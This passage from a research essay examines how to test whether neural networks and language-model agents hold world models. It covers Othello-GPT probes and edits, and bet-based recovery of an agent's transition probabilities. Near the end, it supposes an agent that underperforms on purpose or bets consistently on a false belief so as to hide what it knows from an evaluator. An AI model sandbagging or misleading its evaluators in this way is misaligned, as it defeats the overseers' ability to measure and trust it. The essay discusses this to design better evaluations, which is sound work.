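Researchers with access to a network's activations can also probe and edit them, as they did with the taxi networks. The best-known example used a network that plays the board game Othello.

Othello is a good test because a disc can change colour many times in a game, so a list of moves doesn't directly show what the board looks like. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A new disc turns over any line of the opponent's discs that it traps against another disc of its own colour, and a move is legal only if it turns over at least one disc. The network, Othello-GPT, learned to predict legal moves from lists of moves. As *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) emphasises, nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board.

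Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, whose definition of a world model appeared near the start, wrote the original study, *Emergent World Representations* (2023), with three others. Their linear probes got about a fifth of the squares wrong, while a small neural network used as a probe got fewer than 2% wrong. But the list of moves determines the board, so a powerful enough probe could work out the board for itself from any activations that preserve the list. Success with a complicated probe may therefore show only that the network being probed didn't destroy the information in its input. This is one reason why Li and colleagues later required the function that reads a world model from the activations to be simple.

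Neel Nanda and colleagues largely removed this worry later in 2023. The original probes had looked for black and white discs, but Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players and represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. With the squares labelled this way, a linear probe could read the board accurately. Researchers could identify the labelling from the network's activations but not from its moves, which is consistent with Anderson's argument. The result also shows that a failed probe is weak evidence that a representation is missing, because the researchers may have looked for it in the wrong form.

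### Changing the board in the network's activations

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) retells an analogy that shows the purpose of editing. You are playing Othello near an open window, and a crow outside begins to call out legal moves. You look out and find two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that exactly matches your board. You would naturally conclude that the crow is using the seeds to track the game. To check, you could swap one seed for the other kind and see whether the crow's next call fits the altered grid.

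In the original study, the researchers did the equivalent by adjusting the activations until their probe read one disc as having changed sides, then letting the network continue. Its predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the edited board. This worked even for boards that no legal sequence of moves can produce, where the edits reduced the average number of errors in the network's predicted legal moves from about 2.6 to less than 0.1. A table of positions from past games couldn't do this, because it would have no entry for an impossible board.

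Later work has supported the board representation but made it less clear how the network uses it. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the common view that the network first updates its board and then uses it to work out the legal moves. The network also linearly represents which discs the latest move turned over, and even a single-layer network develops a linear representation of the board. However, *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* (2024), a study of individual neurons, describes many small rules that each update a few squares under particular conditions, with no general procedure for turning discs over. The edits are therefore good evidence that the network uses a state representation, but weaker evidence about the dynamics, which it may handle with a large collection of local rules.

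Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game. They found that the models learned very similar board features and reached up to 99% accuracy in a test that matches features to the board without labelled examples. They consider this much stronger evidence than earlier studies provided. The result makes it unlikely that the board features are peculiar to one network or produced by a flexible probe. But similarity between networks only shows which features training tends to produce, and researchers would have to edit those features to find out whether a particular network relies on them.

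*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines probes with behaviour in another way. Its agent, the language model GPT-OSS-20B, moves through a grid towards a goal. If the agent misses the goal, its behaviour alone doesn't show whether it planned badly or had a wrong idea of the grid. The researchers therefore used probes to extract the agent's map from its activations, and judged its moves by that map instead of the real grid. This is a sensible way to separate mistaken beliefs from poor planning, but it depends on the probe having found the map that the agent actually uses. A match between the map and the moves is weaker evidence of that than a successful edit.

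### Whether edits assume what they are meant to show

Richens and colleagues warn that using edits to prove that a network has a world model risks circular reasoning. An edit counts as evidence for a world model only if the network adapts its behaviour as though the world had changed. But by Richens and Everitt's theorem, an agent that adapts well to a wide range of changes must already have a causal model.

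In the Othello study, researchers tested whether the network would respond consistently. If they had assumed it would, the objection that their argument is circular would be right. But the test could have failed, as a similar test did on one of the shortest-path taxi networks, so the experiment isn't circular, even if a positive result is nearly the same thing as the conclusion.

Choosing an edit for its effect on behaviour risks circularity. Researchers who search millions of possible changes for one that makes the network play as though a disc had changed sides may well find one, whether or not the network has a model of the board. The Othello researchers chose their edits by the probe's output and only then looked at the moves, so the moves were independent evidence. An edit chosen for its effect on behaviour should at least be checked on positions and tasks that played no part in the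 search.

Failed edits are harder to interpret than successful ones. The network may hold the information in a different form, have a second copy elsewhere, or respond erratically because the edit put it in a state that never arises in normal use. Richens and colleagues' procedure avoids these problems because it doesn't read or edit the activations, but for the same reason it can't locate a representation or show that the agent uses one.

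An edit that moves a disc changes the state of the game, but the recovery theorems are about the rules by which states change. To support the internal claim for the corridor robot, researchers would need to edit its stored success rate for right moves, as in the example near the start. Lowering that rate from 0.9 to 0.3 should change which end the robot heads for, and should also move its bets on counts and unbroken runs to the switching points for 0.3. Its bets about left moves should stay the same.

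## What it takes to run a recovery test on a real agent

Nobody seems to have run the recovery procedure on a language model. Searches of preprints up to December 2026 found no attempt, and the published experiments used small agents in mazes and random environments. An evaluator trying it would probably pick an agent that writes and runs code, because such agents take instructions in plain English and work in sandboxes that are easy to copy.

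Suppose the agent has worked on one software project for several weeks and keeps notes. One of the project's automated checks passes only seven times in ten even when the code is correct. The evaluator wants to know whether the agent's choices reflect that 0.7 probability and the corresponding probabilities for everything else the agent can do in the project.

### Counting the questions

Suppose the evaluator can describe the project with 20 states and 5 actions, which gives 2,000 transition probabilities. With 50 attempts per transition, the evaluator needs an answer for each probability at every threshold from 0 to 49 (at 50 only one answer makes sense), so testing them all takes 100,000 goals. Each goal is fairly quick to test, because the evaluator can stop the agent after its opening move.

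The halving search that Richens and colleagues recommend cuts the total to about 12,000 questions. In their experiment, each action had at most five possible outcomes in a given state. If the same is true here, starting with threshold 0 eliminates most transitions, and about 5,000 questions are enough.

Many software commands always give the same result in the same state. If all of them did, the evaluator wouldn't need repeated attempts. The agent could bet on whether a command leads to one of ten listed states or one of the other ten, and five such questions would identify the result. The whole table would take 500 questions.

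### Measuring a leaning

These counts assume that the agent always gives the same answer to the same bet. Language models usually pick their words at random from a probability distribution, so the evaluator has to find out which answer the agent is more likely to give.

An evaluator needs about 1,100 runs to tell an agent that chooses one of two options 55% of the time from one that chooses both equally often. This assumes a cut-off at 52.5% and a 5% chance of error in each case. If the evaluator already knows that the agent favours one option 55% of the time, about 270 runs are enough to find out which. At 1,100 runs for each of the 100,000 goals, the test takes 110 million runs.

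Most of those runs would be wasted, because a competent agent has only a slight preference when the two sides are close. At a threshold where the better side wins nine times in ten, an agent with a regret of at most 0.2 picks the wrong side at most 22.5% of the time, so the majority of 25 runs is right about 99.9% of the time. Near the switching point the majority may well be wrong, but that mistake barely changes the estimate. A halving search with 25 runs per question takes about 300,000 runs.

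Nayebi's estimator, which adds up choice probabilities, needs only one run per threshold, or 100,000 in total. For an agent that errs one time in ten, the random error in each estimated probability is then about 0.04, on top of the estimator's bias. There is no general theorem on how many sampled answers are enough for Richens and Everitt's causal version of recovery, and *Math for AI safety* lists this as an open problem.

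Some providers report the probability a model gives to each possible next word, which can replace the repeated runs. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) uses these figures to measure a model's choice probabilities, and notes that they vary somewhat between runs even when the randomness setting is zero. It also asked the model to state its choice probabilities, but the stated figures differed from those implied by its actual choices. If the agent reasons before it answers, the probability of the final word mostly reflects the conclusion it reached in that run. The evaluator then has to average over many samples of reasoning, so repeated runs are needed again.

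### Naming the states

Twenty states is very few for a software project. Twenty independent yes-or-no facts, such as whether a file exists or a server is running, give about a million states. With five actions, there are more than five trillion possible combinations of state, action and next state. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) points out that the state of a realistic environment may be too large to write out in one prompt. A fixed description can omit facts that affect the next state while including many that don't.

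A fact missing from the state description can ruin the evaluator's estimate. Suppose the check passes more often when the server is quiet, but the state description leaves out the server's load. The agent can then time its attempts to suit its bet, as the corridor robot did with day and night. One remedy is to define the state as a saved copy of the sandbox and restore it before each attempt, so that the agent can't time its attempts and can always try again. But this doesn't restore an outside server that the check relies on.

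The evaluator can also try to recover only part of the table. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) prove a version of the recovery theorem for a *partial world model*, which covers only *affordances*, actions that are likely to have their intended result in the state where the agent takes them. Picking up a block is an affordance for a robot arm beside the block, but not for an arm across the room.

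Their theorem also allows the agent to fail at some tasks. It assumes a deterministic agent whose chance of success falls short of the best achievable by more than ζ on at most a share f of tasks of depth n. (The shortfall here is a difference between two probabilities, not a fraction.) For any ε above zero, the probability that a recovered transition is wrong by at least φ + ε is at most

ρ^(nε)/(1 − ρ), where φ = ½√((1 + ζ)/(n(1 − ζ))) and ρ = 2√(f(1 − f)).

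Suppose n is 100 and the agent falls short by more than 0.1 on one task in twenty. Then φ is about 0.055, and the chance of an error above 0.105 is less than 3%. If the agent fails on one task in five, the formula gives no guarantee at that level of error.

The theorem's weak point is its assumption that failures on different tasks are independent. If an agent wrongly believes the check passes three times in ten, that one belief will make it bet wrongly at nearly every threshold between 15 and 35. The theorem therefore works well when mistakes are unrelated, but it doesn't cover the false beliefs that an evaluator would most like to find.

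### Wording the bets

A bet on 50 attempts lists more than a quadrillion possible records when written as a formal goal, but it takes only one sentence in English: "Either run command A first and then get at most 35 passes in 50 runs of the check, or run command B first and then get more than 35." A language model can read that sentence easily, which gives it an advantage over most agents trained by reinforcement learning.

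The sentence can be misunderstood. A coding agent may start by listing the project's files, as it does in most tasks. That command is on neither side of the bet, so the agent loses immediately, with a regret of 1 regardless of what it knows about the check. The evaluator has to explain that the first command is binding. It also seems fair to let the agent use a calculator beforehand, so that its answer doesn't depend on its mental arithmetic, but it mustn't be able to run the check.

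Cifuentes's bets between two unbroken runs avoid the long lists even in formal language, but for agents that aren't optimal, the proof allows for runs three times as long as for optimal ones.

An evaluator can look for misunderstandings by wording the same decision in several ways. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, did this for decisions about kidney disease screening, games of Werewolf (in which players try to work out who has a hidden role) and the results of social science experiments. They told models to act above a stated probability, told them how bad each kind of mistake would be, or offered them a bet at stated odds. For example, acting above a probability of one third is equivalent to treating a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm.

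For the most capable models, researchers could predict decisions well from a single number per case, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, even under a wording they hadn't used to fit the predictor. Weaker models often used different cut-offs for equivalent wordings, so a recovery test on one of them would partly measure the effect of the wording. The result is encouraging for stronger models, but it concerns yes-or-no facts about a described case, and bets about 50 future attempts may be harder to understand.

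### Checking that the agent is competent

In the corridor, the evaluator could work out an agent's regret from how often it won, because the agent always got back for another attempt. A coding agent's win rate doesn't determine its regret, because the agent can also delete a file, mistype a command or stop early. If it wins 62% of its bets at some threshold, it may have played perfectly on a side with a 62% chance, or it may have bet on a side with a 90% chance and spoiled almost a third of its attempts.

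Measuring the win rate by playing out 1,000 bets would also require 50,000 runs of the check, and those runs would already reveal the check's pass rate, as in the corridor.

The evaluator can avoid both difficulties by building an artificial project and choosing its probabilities. The evaluator then knows the best achievable chance and can compare the agent's choices with it directly. Success there is good evidence about what the agent has learned in the artificial project, but not about its competence in the real one.

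### Why ordinary logs won't do

The agent's logs may contain thousands of decisions about the check, but hardly any will be useful bets. Users ask for the check to pass, while a useful bet needs a goal such as having it pass at most 35 times in 50, which nobody asks for.

Some everyday decisions resemble bets. Suppose the check has failed, and the agent can either rerun it, which takes two minutes, or ask a colleague, which takes twenty. Rerunning it is worthwhile if the chance of a pass is above 0.1. If the agent always reruns it, the log shows that the agent acts as if the chance is above 0.1, and a thousand more such entries would not narrow that estimate. To find the point at which the agent switches from rerunning to asking, the evaluator would need cases where the options take many different amounts of time, and would also have to know how the agent weighs its own time against the colleague's.

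### When the agent does badly

Even if the evaluator's estimate for the check comes out as 0.3 instead of 0.7, the agent may still know how often the check passes. The theorems apply only to agents that do well, so they don't rule out an agent that has a good model but plans badly with it.

*Bellman Language Models* (2026) describes a language model that chose worse moves than a planning program using the model's own probability estimates. The test used a simulated world for a coding agent, with 46 reachable states and some hidden variables. The model was given a one-page description of this world and estimated the probabilities of each move's outcomes. The planning program did as well with those estimates as with the true probabilities, taking 29.94 minutes per task in both cases. When the model chose the moves itself, tasks took 32.96 minutes with quick judgments and 32.21 with reasoning.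 Its choices matched those planned from the true probabilities in only 54% and 59% of states, respectively.

An evaluator who saw only the choices would probably have underestimated the model. But the extra cost was only 8% to 10%, so many of the mismatches may have been between moves of nearly equal value. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 made the quick judgments and the estimates, and the older Claude Opus 5 made the reasoned choices. Claude also wrote the simulated world, which may have made the world's probabilities easy for Claude to guess.

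*What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' task success with their knowledge of the environment more directly. Agents carried out tasks in 30 text-based games and then answered questions about where things were, how rooms connected and which keys fitted which locks. GPT-5.1 completed 69% of the tasks and answered 50% of the questions correctly. Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, completed 34% of the tasks but answered 59% of the questions correctly. The quiz scores aren't quite comparable, because the correct answers depended on what each agent had had a chance to see. Even so, a ranking by task success would have been a poor guide to the quiz results.

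An agent may also do badly on purpose. Suppose it knows that the check passes seven times in ten and picks the worse side of every bet. It will choose "at most k" when k is small and "more than k" when k is large. No pass rate could justify this pattern, and the agent could hardly produce it so reliably without knowing roughly where the switching point is. The evaluator has to test every threshold to notice the pattern, since the original procedure would stop at threshold 0 and record a pass rate of 0.

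A more careful agent would pick a false pass rate, such as 0.05, and bet consistently as if it were true. Its bets would be identical to those of an honest agent with a mistaken belief. The evaluator would need other evidence to distinguish the two, and the logs might provide it. If the agent always reruns the failed check in its ordinary work, it acts as if the pass rate is above 0.1, which contradicts its bets. But the contradiction could also arise because the agent changed its mind, or because it cares less about wasted minutes than the evaluator assumes.

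### Asking for predictions instead

Researchers have extracted world models from trained networks, but by other methods. Letcher and colleagues used Q-values to recover almost perfect models of a simple four-room maze. One training goal was enough when moves always worked, four when wind sometimes disturbed them, and twenty when the agent could be teleported. Language models don't normally output Q-values, but they can answer questions, so most researchers ask them what will happen next.

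Khetarpal and colleagues' theorem concerns choices, but in their experiments they asked a language model for its predictions directly. The model listed the useful actions for a simulated robot arm and predicted their results, and the researchers then searched those predictions for a way to move coloured blocks close together. With three blocks, the search found a rewarding state after 2.75 simulations on average. When the same model had to consider every action, the search found none within its limit of four simulations. Considering only the useful actions also worked better with five and seven blocks. These are averages over only four runs, and they show that a language model's partial predictions can be useful for planning. The experiments didn't test whether those predictions could be recovered from the model's choices.

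In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict the next state in five text environments and counted only exact matches as correct. In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 65% without examples and 77% with three. Two much smaller models reached nearly 100% after training on tens of thousands of recorded episodes. In a simulated online shop, the best score was 66% without such training and only 79% with it.

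Exact matching probably understates what the untrained models knew. Without examples, GPT-5 scored 35% in ALFWorld, below the much weaker GPT-4o-mini's 45%, but three examples raised GPT-5's score to 67%. The examples may have taught it the expected wording as much as the rules of the household. The trained models' scores reflect what a network can learn from those episodes rather than what it knew before.

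Accurate single-step predictions also don't guarantee a usable simulator. Li, Wang and colleagues had agents plan inside one of the trained models and then replayed the plans in the real environment. On average, the plans succeeded at 96% of the agents' normal rate in ALFWorld but only 67% in the shop.

Asking the agent for its predictions takes far less work than inferring a model from its bets. One prompt for each state and action could return all 20 outcome probabilities, so the evaluator would need 100 prompts instead of 100,000 goals. Asking also doesn't require the agent to plan well. But the stated predictions may have little to do with the agent's choices, and an agent that hides what it knows can give false predictions as easily as it can place misleading bets.

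There is some evidence that capable models' predictions and choices agree. Smolin and Wilder found that stated probabilities were fairly good measures of the belief behind a model's decisions, especially in the strongest models. I would therefore ask for predictions first and test them with bets. If the agent predicts that the check will pass 70% of the time, two bets on the number of passes in 50 attempts are a reasonable start. It should back "more than 28" over "at most 28", and "at most 41" over "more than 41". If it makes both choices and is trying to win, it is acting on a pass rate between about 0.57 and 0.83.
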